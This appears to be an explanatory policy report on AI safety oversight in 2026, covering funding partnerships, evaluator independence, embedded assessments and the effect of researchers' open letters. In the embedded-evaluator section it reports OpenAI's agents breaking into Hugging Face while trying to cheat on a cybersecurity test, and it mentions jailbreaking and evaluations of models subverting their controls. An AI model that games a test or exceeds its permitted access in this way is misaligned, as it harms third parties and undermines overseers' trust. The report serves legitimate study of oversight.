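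If the spillover argument is right, companies might not have paid for much of this work alone. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, gave a different reason for contributing. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, she is quoted as saying that no single organisation could solve the hardest problems and that independent teams needed to test different assumptions.

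In February the government said a second round would open in summer 2026. But by August, according to the project's website, applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. No reason was given. AISI still expects to offer other academic grants.

### Who chooses the grants?

AISI's staff ran the selection and drew up the shortlist, and the reviewers and moderation board assessed the final proposals. When AISI announced the results, it did not name the reviewers or board members. It also did not say whether the companies that contributed money had a vote or were excluded from the decisions.

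Companies could have some influence in a few ways. According to the website, "the coalition of funders" may consider larger projects in future, which suggests that backers influence the size of grants, though perhaps not who gets them. Private backers can also invest in researchers who want to turn their alignment work into a business, and presumably choose those investments themselves.

According to the Alignment Project, the fund also has seven expert advisers who guide its "direction and research focus". Most are university researchers, but one, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, which is not among the listed backers. Another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Bengio is also an adviser, and his nonprofit received a grant. Overlaps like these are hard to avoid in a small field. The public descriptions mention no role for the advisers in choosing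 individual projects, but they also do not cover how the fund handles conflicts of interest.

The evidence therefore suggests that AISI, not the companies, controls the grants. It is less clear how much the companies helped shape the topics researchers could apply to study. The question of whether a public body can stay independent while relying on companies' money and models extends beyond this fund.

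### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced a much larger partnership, the AI Biosecurity Lab, on 24 October 2026. The lab will use advanced AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, so it is mainly a project to build resilience to biological threats, including natural outbreaks. It does not make AI models safer.

The government will contribute £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, a reprint of the government's statement. Google DeepMind will take part in research but promises only to "look to provide" access to its models. Basecamp Research, a British company that develops AI for biology,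 will share its models and expertise.

The lab will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee whose members come from universities, industry and charities. It will work with the national agencies for human health, animal health and defence science, and help the medicines regulator prepare for AI-designed drugs. A further £65 million of public money will go to countermeasures against pathogens, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

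*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) noted that the government announced the lab without naming a director, site or start date, or saying over how many years it would spend the £100 million.

### Nvidia's pledge

Ten days earlier the chip maker Nvidia had pledged $250 million worth of computing, $50 million a year for five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The yearly amount is about £37 million at the exchange rate of the time, more than the Alignment Project's entire first round.

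Most of the computing is for the wider British safety and security research community, according to NVIDIA. A smaller part will go to Imperial College London and two new laboratories. One, led by the University of Oxford, works on systems that learn and adapt alongside people, and the other, led by University College London, explores new open-source designs for AI. Both laboratories also do much work outside safety research, so the restriction to agent safety will affect which experiments qualify.

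British cloud companies will supply the computing power, but by mid-October Nvidia had not settled which ones or on what terms, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). The plan includes investments in five British startups in fields such as biology and quantum computing, so Nvidia also has commercial aims in Britain.

### What credits can and cannot buy

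The headline figures for these programmes add together things that researchers cannot use in the same way.

| Contribution | What researchers can do with it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Hire staff, pay volunteers, buy equipment or computing from any supplier | It may not get them a model that a company keeps private |
| Computing | Train small models, or run and retrain open-weight ones and record what happens inside them | It does not pay salaries |
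| Model credits | Give a company's model thousands of questions or tasks and study the answers | They usually cannot examine the model's parameters, and the credits work only with that company's models |
| Access to restricted models | Test or use abilities that the public cannot get | The company sets the conditions |

Suppose a university team needs £300,000 for salaries, £100,000 for a study with volunteers and £100,000 for the use of AI models. A cash grant of £500,000 would pay for the whole project. If the team got £500,000 in model credits instead, it could use only £100,000 of them and would still need £400,000 in cash.

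Credits can also cost the donor less than their stated value. Suppose a company charges £100 for model use that costs it £60 to provide. A £100 credit then costs the company £60, or even less if its computers would otherwise have been idle. This is a reason to be cautious when comparing £200 million in credits and support with £100 million in public cash.

Credits are still valuable to a team whose salaries are already paid. The Biosecurity Lab can use public money to hire biologists and the companies' credits to give them far more access to AI than they could otherwise afford. Nvidia's computing could help interpretability researchers who have salaries but not enough processors to study large open-weight models. However, a safety researcher comparing several companies' closed models would need credits from each company.

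### What the partnerships have achieved

Joint testing has the clearest results. By May 2026 the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Companies changed their products in response to at least some of the findings. These changes do not prove that models are safer overall, since each new generation brings new abilities as well as new safeguards. Md Raz, a researcher at New York University, told CyberScoop that in his experience commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak, but joint testing is only one possible reason.

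Partnerships have also produced new safeguards. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, on a classifier that detects attempts to misuse its models for nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not easily have built it alone, because much of the information needed to tell harmless questions about nuclear physics from worrying ones is secret. Anthropic has put the classifier into use and judges from early data that it works well in real conversations. The company also planned to share the method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards.

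The research programmes are too recent to have a comparable record. The Alignment Project awarded its first grants only in February 2026, and research on the theory of training or incentives can take years. The Biosecurity Lab and Nvidia's programme have so far produced promises of resources.

The public sees too little of the American testing to judge it well. ABC News contrasted the center with the federal agency for road safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data. The center's officials have begun to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Some critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while supporters of the change think it could bring the center more influence and money. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support.

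The partnerships also leave out some important subjects. Companies promised in 2023 to do research on bias and privacy, but the later testing agreements, as NIST describes them, do not include it. The June framework tests for cyber abilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but good at manipulating people could stay below its threshold.

Some members of Congress want to replace the voluntary arrangement with a legal duty. On 10 November 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models, and information about their training and safety tests, before release or after major changes. The NSA would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological risks, and could take another 30 if necessary. Developers would generally have to follow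 its recommendations before release, MeriTalk reported. If the NSA missed the deadline, developers could release the model anyway, so the law would work only if the agency had enough staff to finish its reviews.

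## Can public bodies set their own agenda when they depend on companies?

Staff at a public body that tests a company's unreleased models know that the company can withdraw its permission. They may therefore avoid questions the company dislikes, even if nobody at the company has ever complained about one. The same could happen at a body that relies on a company's model credits or hopes to recruit its engineers.

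### Avoiding a question without being told to

Suppose an institute runs ten tests a year on a company's unreleased models. Its scientists are considering an extra study of whether the company's chatbot makes people emotionally dependent, which they think is worth as much as two ordinary tests. If they see a 25 percent chance that the company would respond by withholding its models for a year, they would lose 2.5 tests on average by doing the study, so they would drop it. They would do so even though the company had made no threat and their estimate might be far too high, and outsiders could not tell that worry about losing access was the reason.

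This makes it hard to tell how often such avoidance happens. AISI does report some things that embarrass companies. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026). But developers usually want to know about such flaws so they can fix them. Research on whether a popular product manipulates its users is a harder test of independence. AISI's agenda includes that subject, but an agenda doesn't show which studies the staff considered and dropped.

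Public bodies also depend on politicians, who control their budgets, appoint their directors and can stop them from publishing. This dependence is partly legitimate, because voters elect governments, and a government, unlike a company, is entitled to tell its institute to study cyberattacks before bias. However, politicians can also suppress awkward results. Reducing one kind of dependence can increase the other, as when an institute replaces a company's credits with public money and comes to rely more on the finance ministry.

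### The White House and the US center

In 2026, political control of the US center was much easier to see than any influence from companies. Its officials were reporting informally to a White House office, the center had no permanent head, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

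In May, the Commerce Department removed a web page about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and did not say why. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of particular models.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the center. It said in a statement that President Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership. A White House official had been more direct in October, when the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials. CNA reported that the official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI.

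This argument has some merit. Transformer found that the center played only a minor part in the government's decision to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable. Its staff appear to have tested the model days before it went offline, but their results seem to have had little effect on the decision. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the center, and more independence would not have given it more influence over that decision.

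Closer supervision also has a drawback. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security encourages secrecy and makes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights lower priorities. No public evidence shows that the White House has changed any of the federal center's findings, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice such a change while assessments of particular models remain unpublished.

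Political control can also work against the companies. Collin Burns, the director whom the White House removed in April, was a former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer reported that he was removed partly because the administration was hostile to the company.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

The best evidence on dependence on companies for information comes from outside government, from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a California nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced models. METR works with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, according to its website, so what it can see and say also matters to public bodies.

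From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave them internal data on training and computing power, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, and let them interview employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

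METR also found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. Its staff were not confident in this finding, because their view of several bottlenecks changed more than once as Anthropic gave them more detail. An evaluator with slightly less access might have reached a different conclusion without knowing it.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material. The conclusions did depend on redacted material, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to trust its judgement far more than they should on a question this important.

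Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that they could serve as "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't judge how much of the removed evidence would have helped a rival, because they can't read it.

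Still, METR does not appear to keep quiet to protect its access. In May 2026 it publicly stated that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with questions that were too coarse. Anthropic then gave METR more access. In November METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how fast development was accelerating, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

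METR can criticize the companies it evaluates partly because it doesn't take payment from them, although they give it access and free model use. Donations fund its work, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic also had a reputation for openness to protect, and a company without such a reputation might have ended its relationship with METR in May.

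### People who move between companies and government

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned at a frontier developer. Paul Christiano pioneered safety techniques while running a team at OpenAI. He became head of AI safety at the US institute in April 2024 and still held the job in July 2026. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, called him "precisely the caliber of expert we need", according to Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024).

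People also move from government to companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Later that year Rishi Sunak, whose government had founded AISI, became a part-time adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft. An official who hopes for a job like that may be reluctant to antagonize the company, even if no one has discussed one with them.

Rules in both countries address the more obvious conflicts. US law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, so someone who keeps a large shareholding in a developer cannot test its models. Ethics rules also normally bar new officials from working on specific matters involving a recent employer for a year. After leaving government, officials may never represent anyone before it on a specific matter in which they played a substantial part. Britain's Advisory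 Committee on Business Appointments told Sunak not to lobby the government for either company for two years after leaving office, and not to use privileged information. The committee could not punish former ministers who ignored it. The government abolished it that October and transferred its work to other bodies.

Stricter rules would limit the expertise agencies can use. If an agency applied the one-year rule without exceptions, a recruit from OpenAI could not test OpenAI's models, where their knowledge would be most useful. A ban on hiring from developers would also have excluded some of AISI's most senior scientists. The published results don't suggest that such people test their former employers' models less rigorously. AISI and the US center both employ former OpenAI staff, but the company documents that list AISI's discoveries include none from the US center, so employing such staff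 cannot explain the difference.

People who have spent years at a developer may share its ideas about which problems are interesting, and no rule on shareholdings can change that. An institute could balance them by also hiring specialists in public health, criminology or consumer protection, who would ask different questions.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a developer. The idea became popular after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The outside researchers who investigated had six days in total at OpenAI's offices. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they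 considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise.

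Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and pays it for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) pointed out that Accenture and Anthropic had been running a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose far more than its fee if it upsets Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess.

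Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October and described in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026), comes closer to the promise. OpenAI announced four pilot projects a month later. Their terms are described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the companies' announcements at length.

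| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with office space, company hardware and tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No prior approval. Limited redactions, for example of customer data and some model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
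| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, with at least one internal-only model | No results on internal-only models. OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Data from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, to look for misaligned behaviour | Scope narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and systems, to monitor and debug training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

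Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. Staff can point out problems that an outsider would never think to look for, so restricting contact with them limits what assessors think to investigate as well as what they can find out.

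OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. They can also ask OpenAI to confirm in writing what they have learned informally, and Apollo may say publicly if the company refuses. Some of the restrictions are reasonable for a first attempt, since an outsider who can read everything is a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached no sensitive information.

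The choice of topics is a more serious problem than the access. Mowshowitz observed that none of OpenAI's four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first task on Amodei's list. Goodfire's project looks more like technical help for OpenAI than oversight of it. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and the prospect of such a deal might make any evaluator more cautious about criticizing the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, but these are easier to apply to individuals than to takeover bids.

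OpenAI's staff may also be reluctant to talk. In October the company fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, that fear would make an evaluator's interviews less useful.

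Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank supervisor works for a public authority, and the bank can't end the arrangement or decide which risks the supervisor examines. Today's embedded evaluators have no such protection. They give the public more information than it had before, but they don't give a public body control over the agenda unless the law lets that body choose the evaluators or send its own staff.

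### A legal right of access

A legal right of access would address the problem in the example of the institute and the chatbot. If the company had to provide its models no matter what the institute studied, the 25 percent risk would fall to almost nothing and the scientists would do the study. The EU's AI Office already has such a right for general-purpose models, and the bill that Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in Congress would create a limited one for the NSA. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei now wants embedded evaluators and outside testing written into US law too.

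The EU has been able to enforce its rules only since August, so there is little evidence yet of how well this works. An official with a right to information still has to know what to ask for. METR learned much from voluntary interviews that it might not have known to request in a formal letter, and employees may be more guarded with a regulator that can fine their company. A public body would probably do best with both a legal right to information, for when a company refuses, and a working relationship with the company for other cases.

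A legal right to test models also wouldn't make the US center politically independent. Even if Congress let it test every new model, the White House could still stop it from publishing the results. To protect the center's agenda, the law would also need to give its director a fixed term and specify who can remove them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Governments have tried to reduce this kind of conflict in other industries, and one attempt, in the Indian state of Gujarat, produced unusually good evidence. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors had a reputation for reporting whatever the client wanted.

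Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. In a two-year experiment, they randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors could earn more for being accurate.

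Auditors under the reformed system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also polluted less, and the worst polluters cut the most. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't separate the effect of the central fund from that of the repeat measurements. Still, auditors in the same industry became far more honest when the factories no longer chose and paid them.

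For AI, the equivalent would be a fund that all frontier developers pay into and a public body uses to assign evaluators. Anthropic could still pay for its own assessment through the fund, but it could no longer pick Accenture to do it. The Alignment Project already does something similar for research grants. Companies supply part of the money, but AISI runs the selection.

The comparison with Gujarat has limits. An inspector can check a factory audit by measuring the smoke again, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is misaligned, so two honest evaluators may disagree. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and many auditors. There are only a handful of frontier developers and perhaps as few capable evaluators, so random assignment would often produce the same pairs. The regulator in Gujarat could punish factories, whereas AISI and the US center cannot punish developers.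 Finally, much of the evidence about a model never leaves the company, unlike a factory's emissions, so a pooled fund would have to come with legal access to that evidence.

### Protection for outside researchers

A public body would depend less on companies if it could also draw on independent university researchers, but many university researchers currently need the companies' goodwill. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers' terms of use can prohibit the tests needed to find dangerous behaviour. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot give harmful advice may lose their account or face legal action.

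Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Companies would also protect these researchers' accounts from suspension, and an independent party, such as a university body, would help decide who qualifies for this protection. Some screening is needed because criminals can also claim to be doing research, but a company that screened applicants alone could exclude its critics.

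A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, and existing law gives researchers limited help. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt this kind of research from a ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' main difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

Employees who talk to outsiders also need protection. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators among those who can receive such reports. If Balesni and Korbak are right about why OpenAI dismissed them, the law might not have protected them. Legislators could add evaluators to the list fairly easily.

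Protection for researchers would most help the study of products already in use. It would not give anyone access to unreleased models, so public bodies would still have to study those themselves or rely on embedded evaluators.

### The right to publish

Evaluators have increasingly tried to address redactions by negotiating the right to describe them. METR could say which of its conclusions rested on removed evidence, and Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its findings. These disclosures stop a company from using redactions to make a partial investigation look complete, and give it a reason to redact less, because readers will notice the gaps.

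Such a right still doesn't let anyone else check the evidence. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but a review by a safety institute with security-cleared staff would be more convincing. Anthropic's concern about giving rivals a roadmap is a good reason not to publish certain details, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a government that can keep them secret.

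The institute would then need its own right to publish a conclusion within a set time, without approval from the company or a minister. Security officials could still remove details that would help an attacker. Without that right, giving the institute the full evidence might not inform the public. For example, a company that redacted parts of its evaluator's report could have sent the full evidence to the US center in 2026, but the US government had by then stopped publishing such reports.

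## Did researchers' public appeals between 2015 and 2025 change policy?

AI researchers made four widely signed public appeals between 2015 and 2025. One led to research grants, and another probably influenced British policy in 2023. None brought about the pause or the ban that some signatories wanted.

### How to judge an appeal

An appeal can have four kinds of effect. It can get journalists and the public to discuss the subject. It can put the subject on the official agenda, so that ministers meet about it and civil servants are assigned to work on it. It can bring in money for research. It can also lead to rules that a regulator or court can enforce. An appeal may have one of these effects without the others.

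The attention an appeal received is fairly easy to measure, but showing any other effect requires evidence that the appeal made a difference. Political scientists often use process tracing, which means looking for documents or testimony that link a suspected cause to a decision, then checking what else could explain the decision.

Suppose a minister founds a testing body two months after an open letter. The timing proves little, because a popular new chatbot could have prompted both. A memo in which advisers discussed the letter before the decision would be good evidence of the letter's influence. A later speech quoting the letter would be weaker evidence, since politicians often cite experts who support decisions they have already made. If the minister approved the funding before anyone had seen the letter, the letter can't have prompted the funding, though it may have affected how the body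 spent it.

| Appeal | What the signatories wanted | Some of those who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial | Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Musk, Russell, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio |
| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Global priority for the risk, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Hassabis, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei |
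| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Bengio, Hinton, Wozniak, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon |

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised the extinction statement. The Future of Life Institute organised the other three appeals.

### The 2015 letter and its grants

The 2015 letter followed a conference in Puerto Rico and came with a research agenda whose topics included how to verify that a system does what its designers specified, how to protect it from attack and how to keep it under human control. Days later Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for such research. In July 2015 the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, chosen from almost 300 applications.

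The link is strong because the same organisation published the agenda, received the money and chose projects that fitted the agenda. The public letter may not have been necessary, though. Musk had attended the conference and had been warning about AI since 2014, so he might have paid for the research anyway.

An effect on governments is much harder to establish. In October 2016 the Obama administration made safety and security one of the seven strategies in its plan for federal AI research. By then almost two years had passed since the first appeal, and a Google DeepMind system had beaten one of the world's best Go players, which gave officials another reason to take AI seriously.

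### The pause that did not happen

No pause followed the March 2023 letter. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next large model, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that summer. *When Push Comes to Shove in the Race for AI Systems* (Stern, 2023) reports that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in September that he had hoped for a mainstream conversation about a pause but was not hearing one from technology companies.

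The letter attracted enormous attention. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* reports that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors signed it. Signature counts deserve some caution because the organisers stopped accepting signatures for a time over worries about fake names, according to *On the FLI Open Letter*, a collection of reactions.

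The institute also pointed to two events in the same week. A policy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO called on governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. These events show only that others were worried at the same time. UNESCO's members had agreed on the framework in 2021, and the commission did not stop the releases.

The European Parliament provides better evidence. In April 2023, twelve members working on the AI Act responded publicly to the letter. They rejected some of its more alarming language but shared its main concern, and they called for a global summit on AI. Their response links the letter directly to the official agenda. The link does not extend to the AI Act itself, because the European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021 and EU governments had suggested rules for general-purpose systems in December 2022, both before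 the letter.

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) found that almost none of the early signatories it covered had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and that a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. The two MIT researchers emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line".

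Most of the signatories interviewed wanted the letter calling for a pause to get someone's attention. Some hoped to give developers an excuse to be careful, since a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. Others wanted to reach regulators or the public. The letter did better by these aims than its failure to bring about a pause suggests. But the interviews took place after publication, when it was already fairly clear that companies would not stop, and people tend to remember their hopes as modest once the ambitious ones have failed. The sample also leaves out everyone who refused to sign, including the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the letter asked for far too little.

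### From the extinction statement to Bletchley Park

British policy changed in 2023. In March the government published a white paper that favoured light regulation. By November it had hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, acknowledged that the emphasis had shifted towards safety after the white paper, according to the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

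The order of events shows which decisions the two 2023 appeals could have influenced.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 24 April | The government announces £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
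| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | The government announces the summit |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the institute |

The taskforce later became AISI. Its first £100 million came too early for the extinction statement to have caused it, although the pause letter could have contributed. But the UK government also wanted the taskforce to build "sovereign" British capabilities and help public services use the technology. The AI Council, a panel of outside experts that advised ministers, also recommended more national capability in foundation models. Lizzie Greenhalgh, a senior official, told the Lords committee that the council and others had helped drive the creation of the taskforce. She had some reason to overstate the council's role, because the peers had just asked about a rumour that it had failed to alert ministers to the technology.

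TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak asked the three chief executives at their May meeting why they had signed the extinction statement, according to two people with knowledge of the meeting. This would be direct evidence of the statement's influence, but other sources suggest that the meeting took place before the statement was published. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) dates the meeting to 24 May, while *Is the UK's approach to AI regulation evolving?* (2023), published by the law firm Ropes & Gray on 1 June, says the statement appeared earlier that week.

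Sunak may have known about the statement before its publication, since the organisers had to collect the first signatures in advance. Or the two people may have confused the meeting with a later conversation. According to TIME, Sunak used the same meeting to invite the executives to a summit that Britain was already planning. If so, the published statement did not give him the idea for the summit.

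Sunak connected the statement with the institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He quoted the statement in full and said that when so many of the biggest developers warned of such risks, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He then listed what he was doing, beginning with the institute. His argument depended on the developers' signatures. Many academics had signed the pause letter, but the heads of the three leading companies had not.

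Officials gave different reasons when they appeared before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that November (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the summit for Sunak, said its timing reflected the money going into new models. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much and to have abilities that nobody could predict. Emran Mian, a senior civil servant, said the institute was necessary because companies were under commercial pressure and should not assess their own models, and because the science of testing was new enough to need public money.

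Neither man mentioned an open letter in these answers. A letter could still have influenced policy, since civil servants usually present a policy as the result of their own analysis. The extinction statement probably made it easier for Sunak to put extreme risks at the centre of a programme he had already begun. Britain would probably have had a taskforce, and perhaps a summit, without it.

The programme brought money but no binding rules. By November Camrose expected the institute to get about £400 million over the rest of the decade. Sunak quoted the statement in a speech, but said in the same speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand. Nine companies agreed at the summit to let governments test their models, but Clifford told MPs that the companies could in theory withdraw the next day.

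Bletchley's most lasting international product is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the 28 countries at the summit, including the United States and China, agreed to commission. More than 30 countries and international organisations now nominate experts to advise on it, and AISI provides part of its secretariat, but Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations in it. Later summits put less emphasis on safety. Clifford told MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two as safety summits, but France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and India followed in 2026 with the AI Impact Summit.

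### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, a much stronger demand than signatories had made in 2023. Its signatories were also more varied, and included AI scientists, retired military leaders, members of the British royal family and allies of President Trump. At the same time, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64 percent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never build it.

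The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Singapore and China had not adopted such a prohibition by early December 2026. Trump's 2026 order on the term "Super Intelligence" is not evidence that the statement influenced policy, because the order only renamed ordinary AI.

The 2023 and 2025 appeals made different requests in different political settings, so their different results do not show that a broad coalition is worse than a narrow one. A government can satisfy a request to make something a priority by holding a summit, whereas a ban would require it to stop some of its most valuable companies from doing what they were founded to do. In 2023 Sunak was looking for an area in which Britain could lead, and by late 2025 the US government was treating AI mainly as a contest with China.

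### Do expert warnings change minds?

Legislators respond to expert information, but no more than they respond to stories. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Some emails contained expert information about AI policy, some told a story, and the rest only described the think tank. The researchers then counted how many offices clicked on links, registered for a webinar or attended it.

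Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent compared with the plain description, and stories raised it by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so 100 responses to the plain email would correspond to about 128 to the expert email and 134 to the story. Expert information and stories worked about equally well, as did emails about ethics and emails about economic competition. The experiment measured only early engagement, such as a legislator's assistant clicking on a link, and not whether the emails affected votes. It also didn't test open letters with famous signatures.

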